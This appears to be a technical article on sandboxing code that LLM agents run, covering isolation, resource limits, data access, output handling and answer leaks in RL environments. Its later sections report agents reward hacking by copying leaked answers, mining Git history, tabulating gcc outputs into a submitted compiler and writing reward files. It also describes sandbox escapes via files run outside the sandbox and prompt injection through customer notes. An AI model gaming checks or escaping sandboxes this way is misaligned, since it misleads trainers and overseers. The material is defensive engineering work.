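| Bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar tool | 30 ms | The host's kernel |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | A separate kernel in the microVM |
| gVisor | 200 ms | The Sentry |
| Docker, without administrator rights | 300 ms | The host's kernel |

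Their experiments cover only Sandlock, which they built, and Docker, so the other startup times are presumably estimates. Docker is the slowest to start, even though it isolates code less strongly than Firecracker. It spends much of that time preparing the packaged filesystem and the network, so stronger isolation doesn't have to mean a slower start.

### GlucoAgent's container, line by line

*GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete specification of its sandbox. Its agent predicts a person's blood glucose up to two hours ahead. For each forecast, the model, Claude Opus 5, can run up to 14 Python programs on that person's glucose readings, meals, heart rate and activity. The programs run in bubblewrap with every namespace separate from the host's.

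| Part of the sandbox | Setting | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| `/input/case.json` | Read-only; one person's data up to the time of the forecast | Code that damages its input or looks up later readings |
| `/work` | Writable; scratch files and two helper modules | Files left elsewhere on the machine |
| Python and its packages | Read-only | A changed library that affects later programs |
| `/usr`, `/proc`, `/dev`, `/tmp` | Read-only or virtual | Access to the host's own files, processes and devices |
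| Network | An empty namespace | Data leaving the sandbox, or answers coming in |
| Elapsed time | 8 seconds | A program that waits forever |
| Processor time | 8 seconds | An endless calculation |
| Memory | 512 MiB of address space | A huge table that starves the host |
| File size | 1 MiB per file | One file that keeps growing |
| Open files | 64 | A loop that opens files without closing them |
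| Environment variables | Cleared, then rebuilt from a fixed list | Inherited passwords |
| Memory dumps after a crash | Off | Large files containing private data |
| Printed output | 32,000 bytes per stream | A flood of text in the model's prompt |

To use this sandbox, the shop would replace the glucose data with `/input/orders.csv`. Files in `/work` persist between programs, but each program starts a new interpreter, so the variable `orders` doesn't exist yet. The program has to load the table first:

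```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("/input/orders.csv",
                     parse_dates=["promised", "delivered"])
```

The remaining four lines of the original program run unchanged and print the medians. A table of 1,000 rows should stay well within all the limits.

If the model's code tries to read `orders_2019.csv`, both `open` and `pd.read_csv` fail with an ordinary "file not found" error. An attempt to overwrite the original table with the delays fails because `/input` is read-only. If text in a customer's note leads the model to write code that sends addresses to a website, that code fails because it has no network access. The host can block all of these without a syntax-tree check, though a check could still give the model a clearer error message.

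The specification lists no limit on the number of processes or the total size of `/work`, so a program could fill the disk with many small files. If the time and memory limits are Linux's ordinary per-process ones, as the list suggests, each process the program starts also gets its own allowance. The host's kernel handles every system call, and the specification lists no seccomp filter. These gaps matter less here than they would on a public service, because Sun and colleagues mainly want to keep later glucose readings away from the agent, and they destroy the sandbox after each forecast.

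### What each resource limit prevents

A limit on elapsed time, or wall-clock time, stops programs that wait too long. For example, `time.sleep(3600)` uses almost no processor time but would hold up the agent for an hour.

The time limit also affects what an experiment measures. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) doubled the usual cap of 3,600 seconds per run because it disproportionately cut off slower models, which would have distorted their comparison of model sizes.

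Processor time counts only the time spent computing, added up across all of a process's threads, so a program that keeps eight cores busy uses eight seconds of processor time every second. Sun and colleagues restrict the numerical libraries to one thread, so a calculation reaches both 8-second limits at about the same time. *WeightBench* (2026), a test in which agents write neural-network weights by hand, also sets the processor limit equal to the time allowed for the task.

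A CPU quota slows a program down without killing it. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a group's own machines and can restrict its sandbox to one or two cores when those machines are busy running language models.

If a program uses up the machine's memory, Linux kills a process, which may be the host's or another agent's. A limit on address space usually makes Python raise a `MemoryError` first, which the model can read and respond to. But address space includes memory that a program reserves but never uses, and numerical libraries reserve a lot. A cgroup instead counts the memory in use across all the program's processes, and the kernel kills one of them if the total exceeds the limit.

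Sandlock works without cgroups and counts reserved address space itself. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for "trusted-but-buggy code" but recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

A program that keeps starting copies of itself can leave the machine unable to start anything else, including the command that would kill the program. A limit on the number of processes prevents this. In Sandlock, an attempt to start a process beyond the limit returns an error.

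The disk limit has the clearest justification. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave agents descriptions of known software bugs and asked them to produce inputs that trigger the bugs. In a preliminary run, their smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk. They then made the main filesystem read-only except for the task's directory, and capped two temporary directories at 8 GB and 2 GB. GlucoAgent's limit of 1 MiB per file would stop a loop that keeps adding to one file, but not one that keeps creating new files.

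### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems by attacking them, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, based on its experience. The guidance covers coding agents on developers' computers. These agents run commands with all the user's permissions, and the main threat is prompt injection. The guidance lists three required controls and six recommended ones. GlucoAgent is a different kind of agent, but its sandbox already meets most of these controls.

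| Control | Status | In GlucoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network traffic except to known, trusted addresses | Required | Blocks all traffic |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required | Yes |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Mostly; code can change the helper modules in `/work` |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Yes, apart from Python and the base system |
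| Sandbox the whole development tool and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers the Python programs; the only other tool submits the forecast |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | No |
| Ask the user to approve each exception every time | Recommended | Allows no exceptions |
| Supply only the passwords and keys a task needs | Recommended | Supplies none |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | After every forecast |

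The rule on configuration files matters because coding tools often run commands from these files outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the files can get its own command to run there later.

NVIDIA argues that the operating system should enforce the limits because an application can inspect a command only before it starts. Once the command launches another process, the application can't monitor or control that process. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to run a forbidden one. Limits set by the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

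In another post, the same team describes an internal NVIDIA tool that, much like the shop's agent, turned questions into Python for data analysis. The team concludes that containment limits the damage even when input checks fail.

That argument holds only if everything the agent does goes through the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that protection is incomplete if the agent can call a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox. The shop's `region_of` function is such a tool, and running the code that calls it in a microVM would not make the function safer.

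### Does a trusted agent need this?

SPEAR's developers use a trusted model and internal data, so they might reply that this is too much trouble. NVIDIA allows for this by telling organizations to adapt the controls to their own use and tolerance for risk.

Start-up time is a weak reason to go without this isolation because, as NVIDIA points out, the overhead of virtualization is often modest next to the time spent on calls to the model. Start-up matters more in training. If every program got a new sandbox, a hundred thousand rollouts with ten programs each would take about 8 hours of machine time to start bubblewrap, or 83 hours to start Docker. Developers can avoid most of that by using one sandbox for a whole rollout, as long as it resets whatever should not carry over between programs.

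The work of setting up and maintaining virtual machines is a better reason not to use them. Someone has to provide servers that support hardware virtualization, build the disk images and keep a second kernel up to date. Under a cooperative threat model, that extra kernel protects against attacks that the code isn't attempting. Wang and Zheng similarly recommend microVMs when hostile code from several customers shares a machine.

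But the reply doesn't work against the rest of GlucoAgent's specification. The model filled the disk by accident, and a non-malicious program can just as easily wait forever or overwrite its input. Bubblewrap and a few limits handle most such accidents and add about 30 milliseconds per program, so they seem worth having even for an agent like SPEAR.

The order table with customer notes falls in between. A planted note could make the model write hostile code, but with no network access and only one readable table, that code could do little unless it also exploited a kernel bug. The shop could reasonably accept that risk on a machine that holds nothing else of value. A company that runs agents for many shops on the same machines would need gVisor or microVMs, because one kernel bug could expose every shop's orders.

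## What should the code be able to read?

A microVM can keep a program from accessing other shops' orders, but the program still needs this shop's orders inside the microVM. The developer has to decide which data to put there and whether the program may change them.

### How one program spoils the next

Suppose the shop asks what share of its orders arrives more than two days late. The model adds two days to every promised date and compares:

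```python
orders["promised"] = orders["promised"] + pd.Timedelta(days=2)
late = orders["delivered"] > orders["promised"]
print(late.groupby(orders["region"]).mean())
```

The program prints the right shares. But if the Python session stays open between programs, `orders` still holds the shifted dates. When the model next runs the five lines for the median delay, it gets 1 day for a region whose true median is 3 days. Python raises no error, and 1 day is believable.

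Retries make this worse. If the model had misspelled a column name in the last line, Python would have shifted the dates before it reached the mistake. The corrected program would then shift them a second time.

### Five ways to protect the original

The simplest protection is to keep the original on the host and give the sandbox a copy, which the code can change freely. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, does this in a study where Claude Opus 5.5 reads, repairs and writes the weights of small neural networks. The model's Python session holds copies of the weights, and a separate parent process runs the networks, using only weights that the code has explicitly saved. A change in the session therefore doesn't affect a test by accident. However, the next program in that session can still read the changed values, unless the host supplies a fresh copy for each program.

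NumPy, the numerical array library that pandas is built on, lets the host mark an array as read-only. Code that then tries to change a value in the array gets an error. This catches accidental changes, but code in the same process can often remove the mark. The mark also protects only the array, so the first line of the program above would still succeed. That line builds a new array of dates and puts it in the table in place of the old one.

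A proxy object passes on requests to read the table and refuses requests to write to it. DrugClaw, the medicines agent, puts one around its database object. Python includes a simple proxy for dictionaries, which stops code from replacing an entry but not from changing a list stored inside one. A proxy in the same process also has to hold a reference to the real object, which hostile code may find, just as it may get around the other restrictions inside Python. If the real object is in another process and the proxy only sends messages there, the sandbox contains no such reference.

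If the orders are in a database, the shop can create an account with only SELECT permission, which allows it to read rows. The database server then rejects any command to change the table, and code in the sandbox cannot override this. The shop still has to check which stored functions the account can call, because a SELECT query can call a function that changes rows.

With a read-only mount, the kernel blocks every write to a file, however the program attempts it. Sun and colleagues mount GlucoAgent's data this way. Each program in GlucoAgent starts in a new interpreter, so changes in memory also disappear when the program ends, which would solve the problem with the shifted dates. Even an attacker would need a bug in the kernel to alter the file. The NumPy mark and the proxy inside Python are useful mainly for the clear error messages they give the model.

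### One table for 64 rollouts

A fresh copy of 1,000 orders takes almost no memory. But a table that covers many years might take up 2 GB. If a developer runs 64 rollouts at once on one machine, private copies of that table would need 128 GB, while a shared read-only mapping would need about 2 GB.

When a process maps a file, the kernel makes the file appear as part of the process's memory. The kernel loads the file piece by piece as the process reads it, and keeps one copy of each piece in physical memory, which all 64 processes share.

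The file must have the same layout on disk as in memory, which is true of NumPy's own format and of Apache Arrow, a common format for tables. A CSV file won't work because it is text, and each process would convert it into its own 2 GB table. The whole group needs at least 2 GB of memory, plus room for the programs' results. A program that selects half the rows, for example, usually makes a 1 GB copy of them.

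Some of the protections in the previous section can prevent this memory saving. GlucoAgent's limit of 512 MiB counts address space, so a 2 GB mapping would fail even if the program read only a few rows. The kernel in each microVM normally keeps its own copy of any file it reads, so 64 microVMs could need 128 GB again unless the developer sets up special sharing. The saving is easiest to get with containers or bubblewrap.

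Developers can also use a copy-on-write mapping, which lets the code change the table without giving each process a full copy. The processes share one table, and when one of them changes something, the kernel copies only the affected block of memory, usually 4 KB, for that process.

### Reading can do harm on its own

None of this limits what the code can read. A program that can read a password can print it, and the host sends the program's output to the model. From there the password may end up in a log, a later tool call or the final answer. If the shop let customers talk to its agent, a customer could try to get another customer's address this way, even though the sandbox had no network access.

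The same goes for reference answers, since a program with read-only access can still copy them. The host therefore has to limit what the program can read, which it can do by path, column or date.

### Lists of paths

Code in GlucoAgent's container can read only the paths on an allowlist. The container does not include Sun and colleagues' source code, passwords, home directory or scoring program, or the true glucose values.

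Kundu ran the model's code on a Mac under a profile, a set of rules that the operating system enforces. The first profile was a denylist that blocked only the project's own folder. While preparing the seventh experiment, Kundu noticed that this profile left the cache of models downloaded from Hugging Face readable. In that experiment, Claude would have to tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, had been trained to flatter its users. The cache contained the original Gemma, so the code could have subtracted one set of weights from another and seen exactly what the extra training had changed.

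Kundu then blocked the whole home directory. The current profile also blocks the temporary directories. Within these blocked areas it works as an allowlist, permitting access only to the scratch directory, the Python installation and the project's Python packages. Kundu also audited the transcripts of the earlier runs and found that Claude's code had not accessed any files, so the gap didn't affect those results. Kundu could do this only because the study had logged every program.

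The first profile enforced its one rule correctly, but it failed because other software had stored something useful in a folder the rule didn't cover. This can happen to any denylist after a routine installation. A gap in an allowlist, like a missing feature in Monty, usually causes only an error.

### Removing columns

A file the code needs may also contain data it shouldn't be able to read. The program for median delays needs only the region and two dates. If the host removes the delivery notes column before the table enters the sandbox, the code can't print customers' private details from the notes, and instructions planted in them never reach the model. Leaving the column out of the prompt's description of the table would not be enough, because the code can list every column in the table it receives.

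SPEAR, LinkedIn's agent for improving judges' prompts, can study its training rows in full. For the validation rows, used to choose the best prompt, its code receives only the human label, the judge's answer and whether the two agree. The agent can't see the text that the judge assessed, so it can't copy particular validation cases into the prompt along with their correct answers.

Although Lu and colleagues describe the remaining columns as showing the overall distribution of labels, the values are listed row by row, so code can still count every kind of mistake the judge makes on the validation rows. GEPA and TextGrad, the two prompt optimizers they compare SPEAR with, don't get this information.

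Lu and colleagues argue that, for judges that answer yes or no, the exposure amounts to no more than the validation score, which all the optimizers use. This seems to understate the exposure slightly, because two judges can have the same score when one passes too many cases and the other fails too many, and SPEAR's code could tell them apart. Lu and colleagues accept that the exposure is greater for the judge with five classes.

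One result suggests that exposure to rows during optimization might hurt a prompt's performance on other rows. Lu and colleagues split the 130 validation rows for the recruiting assistant into two halves, using the first to stand for the rows seen during optimization and the second as a test. On employment type, SPEAR's prompt reached a kappa of 0.820 on the first half but only 0.377 on the second, where GEPA's prompt reached 0.691. They can't tell whether the exposure caused the drop or whether 65 rows are too few for a reliable result.

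Lu and colleagues' best evidence against a large effect comes from Banking77, a public set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories. On test rows that no optimizer had used, SPEAR scored 0.927 and GEPA 0.816. Seeing the test labels can't explain SPEAR's advantage there, though this doesn't show what happened with employment type. They plan a version that shows the agent only whether each validation answer was correct, which would test the effect directly.

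### Cutting off the data at a date

Forecasting agents need a different limit, based on time. GlucoAgent forecasts glucose levels from moments in the past so that Sun and colleagues can check the forecasts against later readings, which are already in the same dataset. For each forecast, the host builds one file with everything known about the person before that moment.

The host has to apply the cut-off to the time when each value became known. A heart-rate average for an interval that began before the cut-off may include measurements from after it, so Sun and colleagues check the end of each interval. The shop would face the same problem if it asked an agent to predict late deliveries as of 1 June. Some orders placed before that date now have a delivery date from later in June, so the host would have to blank those dates as well as remove the later orders.

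The sandbox must also exclude the other forecasts' files. Sun and colleagues make a forecast for every hour, and each one reaches up to two hours ahead, so the next forecast's file contains readings that are answers to the current one. They put only the forecast's own file in each sandbox and compute the score outside it. One of the helper modules inside the sandbox repeats the date check, but the code can bypass it by reading the file directly. Sun and colleagues rightly call this second check a convenience rather than a guarantee.

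A cut-off can't remove what the model learned before the rollout. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a training task about betting on past cricket matches. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, whereas well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%, so the model may have remembered some of the results. In another task, about catastrophe insurance, the researchers slightly altered the historical storms so that a model could not recognize the season.

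### What Avalon-M1's training runs revealed

Avalon-M1 is a project at the company General Reasoning that trains a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The agents share files and a message board, and the whole team receives one reward. Training used 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own tools and scoring, and many came from public sources.

Zarov and colleagues checked the environments before training began, then audited 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts every one to three days. They searched the logs for, among other things, attempts to read the scoring files and feedback text that resembled a reference answer. They also looked for large groups of rollouts with identical scores, which can mean that a fixed answer earns most of the marks. For the three best rollouts in each environment, they reconstructed the agents' submissions and checked what each one actually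 did.

By the end they had made 305 fixes in 114 of the environments' code repositories. Many fixes were for crashes or broken tasks. The most common form of cheating they found came from leaked answers. Sixty environments had returned some form of the reference answer to the model, though agents didn't necessarily exploit every leak.

In most of these cases, the environment sent the agent the answer, so the agent didn't need to open a forbidden file. The answer appeared in the feedback on an attempt, in extra data attached to a tool's result, or in an error message meant to help the agent try again. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of software-repair tasks, every failed submission returned the names of all the hidden tests and whether each had passed. Zarov and colleagues cut the feedback down to correctness, scores and counts. An allowlist of paths would not have prevented any of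 these leaks. In the shop's case, an equivalent leak would be an error message reading "expected 3, got 1".

Agents could recover a solution from their surroundings in 14 other environments or groups of tasks, some of which also had the first problem. Several environments had stored the hidden tests where the agent could find them. Those environments now copy the tests into the sandbox only when the agent submits its work, and delete them afterwards.

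Version history was a less obvious source of answers. Programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each saved version of a project as a commit. A typical repair task gives the agent a copy of a real project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's full history, it contains the fix as a later commit. Zarov and colleagues found this in two public collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. In a third, SWE-smith, the bug had been added as an uncommitted change, so Git could show the agent exactly what to undo.

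Agents can still find a fix after the latest commits are deleted, because Git keeps several kinds of pointers to old versions, including a log of where each pointer used to point. Zarov and colleagues therefore rebuilt each project's history so that nothing after the task's starting commit remained reachable. In a later audit, some agents were downloading the fixes from the internet instead.

An agent can also get answers from a tool that produces them. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the sandbox had to contain an existing one, gcc, for the last steps of building a program. One agent used gcc to work out the results for all the practice programs and stored them in a table inside the compiler it submitted. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The environment already tested submissions on altered programs, but the alterations were superficial,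 and the table still matched all 518 of them. Deeper alterations made it fail on 98.6%. Zarov and colleagues say that only newly generated test programs would solve the problem completely.

Because agents in these environments have administrator rights inside the sandbox, Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server outside it. They also considered building and scoring the agents' programs on that server, which would have made tampering inside the sandbox irrelevant, but rejected the idea because code controlled by the agents would have run on the same server as the answers.

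### How other developers clean their environments

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that installed a newer release of the program they were supposed to repair and copied the fix from it. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) lists leaked fixes and hidden tests among the things its audits look for.

| | Avalon-M1 | MiMo-V2.6 | IQuest-Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Rebuilds it without later commits | Removes later commits and references to them | Keeps it up to the starting commit, or removes it if the task doesn't need it |
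| Other traces of the answer | Keeps references on an outside server and adds tests at scoring | Removes build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches | Removes revealing files or builds a new environment with only the required materials |
| Checks during training | Audits logs every one to three days | Audits logs and has a model grade groups of rollouts | Blocks some commands before they run; audits logs with rules and a model |
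| Confirmed cheating | Repairs the environment | Sets the reward to zero | Excludes the rollout from training |

The build files in the second row are easy to overlook. To check that a task is solvable, a developer applies the real fix, builds the project and runs the tests. If the developer then removes only the fix, the compiled program and the caches may still contain it. Xiaomi deletes both but keeps the outside libraries, since the agent needs them to build the project offline.

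Xiaomi also used an agent whose only job was to find leaks. It started from cheating seen in early experiments and found many ways to cheat that had not appeared in training. The developers kept closing these leaks and rerunning the agent until it could no longer cheat in any environment. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts.

Both results depend on what the checking models could recognize. Some evidence also suggests that such cleaning can miss things. In a public set of coding tasks named MiMo, Zarov and colleagues found the reference implementation still on Git's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks. It isn't clear whether those tasks went through the cleaning that *MiMo-V2.6* describes, but if they did, the cleaning missed one of the most obvious places to look.

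IQuest Research takes the strictest approach with ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must recreate a program from its compiled version and documentation. It puts only those two things in a new container. This follows the allowlist principle again, and it avoids having to find every trace of the answer in an old folder. This approach suits repair tasks less well, because the agent needs the project's code and may have good reasons to look through its history.

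### What a copied answer teaches the model

If a leak affects only a test, the developer gets a score that is too high. In training, the leak also changes the model.

Suppose that 16 rollouts attempt the shop's median task and the file with the correct answers is readable. One rollout copies the file and gets a reward of 1. The other 15 do the calculation but make mistakes, and get 0. *MiMo-V2.6* starts from a common formula for turning such rewards into a training signal, called the advantage:

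```text
advantage = reward − average reward of the group
```

The average here is 1/16, so the rollout that copied has an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others has −1/16. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the first rollout, including the line that opened the answer file. It makes the honest attempts slightly less likely, even those with only one small mistake. The model gets better at finding answer files, which the real shop doesn't have, but not at calculating medians.

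Xiaomi's correction sets the reward for confirmed copying to zero before calculating the average. In this example, all 16 rewards become equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If four other rollouts had solved the task honestly, the one that copied would get an advantage of −4/16 and the honest four 12/16 each, so training would discourage copying. IQuest Research instead excludes the rollout, which removes the reward for copying without discouraging it, although its training design also includes penalties for reward hacking.

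The way developers choose training tasks could amplify an undetected leak. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trains agents on several kinds of tasks and devotes 60% of the sampling budget to tasks that the model has solved at least once. Among these, it favours tasks with a recent success rate near 25%, to turn occasional successes into reliable ones. Under its formula, a task solved in two of eight rollouts is about 90 times as likely to be chosen as one solved in all eight. This makes sense when the successes are genuine, but if both came from a leaked answer, the same rule would send many more rollouts to that task just as the model was learning to find the leak.

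The habit of copying answers may also spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models that learned to cheat in realistic coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. It is therefore worth removing answers before training starts, because even with daily audits, copying may be rewarded in thousands of rollouts before anyone notices.

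## What may the code write, and how do its results come out?

Most sandboxes let the code write only to the scratch directory. Otherwise, code in one rollout could save the answers where later rollouts can read them, and removing the answers before a rollout starts would do little to hide them.

### The scratch directory

The shop's agent might clean up its 1,000 orders once, save the result and use it in several later programs. At about 40 bytes per order, the saved table would be about 40 kilobytes, so 10 megabytes of scratch space would be generous. A simple way to enforce that limit is to give the scratch directory its own 10-megabyte filesystem. A program that fills it gets a "no space left" error, and the host's disk is unaffected.

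If code could write to the folder that holds Python's packages, one program could change pandas for every program that runs after it. NVIDIA advises blocking writes outside the workspace because they can let an attacker keep access after the program ends or run code outside the sandbox. Limiting writes to a single directory also means the host has to inspect or delete only that directory.

The directory usually lasts as long as the task. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' saved state, describes the common arrangement, in which the agent's software creates a container for a task, runs the agent's tool calls in it and removes it when the task ends. NVIDIA recommends managing the sandbox's lifetime this way so that code, secrets and other valuable material don't pile up.

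Leftover state can also cause errors that are hard to trace. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that expects a tool to return dates with the month first. Because of state left over from earlier use, the tool returns them with the year first, and the agent's analysis is wrong even though the log shows only a successful call.

Deleting the container removes only local state. If an agent has used a host function to mark an order as delivered, the shop's database keeps that change.

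### Persistent sessions and fresh processes

Within one task, the developer can keep a Python session open or start a new process for every program. *I-PTC* (2026), a design for agents that call their tools from Python, keeps the session open. It creates one dictionary of variables when the agent runs its first program and reuses it until the task ends, so imports, functions and tables remain available. It also runs each program one statement at a time. If the fourth statement fails, the results of the first three are kept, so the agent can correct its mistake without repeating a slow calculation.

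The same feature lets a failed program and its corrected version each shift the shop's promised dates, so the dates move twice. *I-PTC* argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people who use notebooks, because an agent's programs, outputs and errors form one ordered record that the model can consult. That record helps when the confusion comes from running code out of order. But the shop's two programs ran in order, and the record helps only if the model notices that the first one already shifted the dates. Some agents, including SPEAR, also trim the record as it grows.

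Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) went to the other extreme with SimpleAgent, which they built in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* to test models on finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. SimpleAgent runs each program in a new sandbox, so no variables or files carry over. The model still sees the whole conversation and can copy code from an earlier attempt, but it has to send that code again each time.

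SimpleAgent did well despite this. Six models each attempted 17 tasks five times, and all six wrote correct code more often with SimpleAgent than when they had to answer in one go without running code. The success rate rose from 32.9% to 65.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.8% to 85.9% for Claude Opus 5. With OpenHands, a general coding framework that kept the agent's files throughout each attempt, five of the six models did worse than with SimpleAgent.

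The results show that agents can manage without saved state, at least when the whole solution fits in one program. They don't isolate the effect of persistence, because OpenHands also had internet access and many more tools, and 83 of its 510 runs hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 for SimpleAgent.

GlucoAgent runs each program in a new interpreter but keeps a scratch directory until the forecast is finished. This prevents a stray variable from affecting a later program. However, the agent must save anything later programs will need, and reloading the data takes a little of each program's 8 seconds.

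A fresh process also makes a result easier to repeat. To rerun the seventh program in GlucoAgent, a developer needs the program, the input file and the scratch directory as it was before the program ran. In a persistent session, the developer would first have to rerun the previous six programs in order, including any that failed halfway. For an agent like the shop's, fresh processes with a scratch directory seem the better default. A persistent session makes sense when loading the data takes minutes, and the host can still restore a fresh copy of the original table before each program.

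### Printed output and its limits

Most results leave the sandbox as printed text, which goes straight into the model's prompt, so the host has to limit the length of the output. If the agent printed all 1,000 orders with `print(orders.to_string())`, the output would be about 40,000 bytes, and the model would have to read all of it to find a few medians.

Sun and colleagues keep at most 32,000 bytes each of a program's normal output and its error output. If a program prints more, the host keeps the beginning and the end, with a marker between them showing how many bytes were printed and how many are missing. Keeping the end is useful because Python puts the error itself on the last line of an error report. With the shop's orders, the host would drop about 8,000 bytes, or 200 orders, from the middle of the table.

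The marker signals that the model should do the counting in Python. Without it, the model might count the late deliveries among the remaining 800 orders and report the number as if it covered all 1,000. The limit applies to each program separately, so fourteen programs at the limit would still add 448,000 bytes of normal output to the prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore also tell the model to print only what it needs for its next decision. SimpleAgent limits output to 10,000 characters per program.

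The host should apply the output limit while it reads. If it collects all the output before truncating it, a program that prints in an endless loop can fill the host's memory, even though the sandbox's own memory limit is working.

A program also returns an exit code, which is zero if Python finished without an error. SimpleAgent accepts a solution only if the most recent program returned zero. This is a weak check, because a program can finish without an error after testing the wrong thing. Of the 501 solutions that SimpleAgent accepted, 146 failed Hamdi and colleagues' independent evaluation.

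### Returned objects and the trouble with pickle

Sometimes the host needs the result itself, such as the table of medians, rather than printed text. If the code runs inside the host's own Python process, as with a syntax-tree check, the host can read the variable directly. But if the program may define classes, that variable may hold an object with methods defined by the program. When the host compares or prints such an object, Python can run those methods with the host's permissions. DrugClaw's ban on class definitions removes the usual way of making such an object.

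When the code runs in another process, its result must be sent to the host as bytes. Python's own format for this, pickle, can store almost any Python object, including a whole table with its date columns. It stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls. The host runs these instructions when it loads the pickle, so a program that cannot open a network connection inside the sandbox could leave a pickle that opens one from the host. Inspecting the object after loading is too late, because the function has already run. Python's documentation warns against loading pickles from untrusted sources.

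JSON can hold only text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists, and dictionaries with text as keys. The host's JSON reader builds these values and calls nothing that the file names. The program for median delays could end like this:

```python
import json
with open("/work/result.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(medians.to_dict(), f)
```

JSON has no type for dates, so the program has to turn them into text and the host has to turn them back. For large tables, a format such as Apache Arrow is more practical. Pickle is still reasonable for files that only the sandbox will read, because the code that loads them runs under the same restrictions as the code that saved them. For example, GlucoAgent can fit a statistical model in one program, pickle it in its scratch directory, and load it in the next program.

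The host should also check that the data have the expected form. In GlucoAgent, the model reads the printed results and submits its final forecast as JSON through a separate tool, rather than as a file from the sandbox. The host rejects the submission unless it contains the exact times for that forecast and one finite number for each. It has to check that the numbers are finite because Python's JSON reader also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"). In training, a single `NaN` reward would make its group's average reward `NaN`, and then the advantage of every rollout in the group would be `NaN` too. Zarov and colleagues search Avalon-M1's logs for rewards that are not finite numbers.

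GlucoAgent must also cite the programs that support its forecast. After each program runs successfully, the host issues a reference containing a hash (a short fingerprint) calculated from the forecast's details, the program and its output. The host accepts only references it has issued for the current forecast. In a sample of 576 forecasts, it rejected 39 submissions, 38 of them because the model had cited a reference that didn't exist. The model corrected every one. A reader can look up the cited code and its output, but the check can't establish that the program supports the forecast.

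### Files that other programs act on

Even a plain text file is dangerous if the program that reads it treats it as instructions, and software developers' computers have many programs that do. For example, an editor reads a project's settings to find out how to build and test it, and those settings may contain commands.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), an overview of research at the company Pillar Security, lists seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In the typical case, the sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but those rules let the agent write a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox later ran something because of that file.

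Cohen and colleagues say that this describes almost every case, which seems a little strong, since only four of the seven clearly fit. The other three involved a denylist with gaps, a list of safe commands that checked only the command's name, and a powerful background service that the agents could reach. Pillar also sells software that monitors this kind of handover, but the vendors fixed five of the seven problems, and Google accepted the other two as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit.

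Cohen and colleagues recommend that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and that the user approve any file that could cause something to run on the host. An easier solution for the shop is to keep the scratch directory outside any folder that an editor or other automatic tool watches, and to copy out only `result.json`.

### Graders that trust the sandbox

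In training, the grader may read files that the agent could have written. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could create. Requiring JSON doesn't prevent this, since `{"score": 1.0}` is valid JSON. They found the same kind of mistake in a proof checker, which recorded only the types of a project's definitions, so an agent could change what the definitions contained. In another task, agents had to reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form, but their build could include the original source file.

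If the result is data, the host can avoid this by calculating the score itself. It reads the shop's medians from `result.json`, compares them with reference answers that never enter the sandbox, and ignores any other file. This works less well when the agent has to produce a program, because the grader must run that program somewhere.

Many of Avalon-M1's tasks are of this second kind. Its agents have administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, so they can rewrite nearly any file there, including the compiler, the system libraries and the program that runs their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust gVisor's kernel, the server that manages the task and the other services outside the sandbox, but nothing inside it.

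The server keeps the reference answers and puts the hidden tests into the sandbox, in a randomly named directory, only for grading.

The server also checks whether the agent has tampered with the compiler or the files used in grading. During setup, it records a list of these files and the time each one last changed. It later fetches a new list and compares the two. An agent can reset a file's modification time, but Linux also records a change time, which the agent could falsify only by setting the system clock. The sandbox forbids that, so the comparison still detects replaced files. The server repeats the comparison after grading and before it awards credit, presumably because the submitted program runs during grading and could alter files then.

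### The designs that Avalon-M1 rejected

Running the submitted program in a jail, a stricter sandbox of its own, would limit what it can do during the test. Zarov and colleagues don't rely on this because a jail can't show where the program came from. One task asked agents to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust, and one agent submitted a Rust program that merely started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to prevent this by using bubblewrap to create a jail, but bubblewrap didn't work with administrator rights in that sandbox, and the grader had been running programs without it and without warning. Even a working jail would not have revealed a Python interpreter or a table of answers built into the program.

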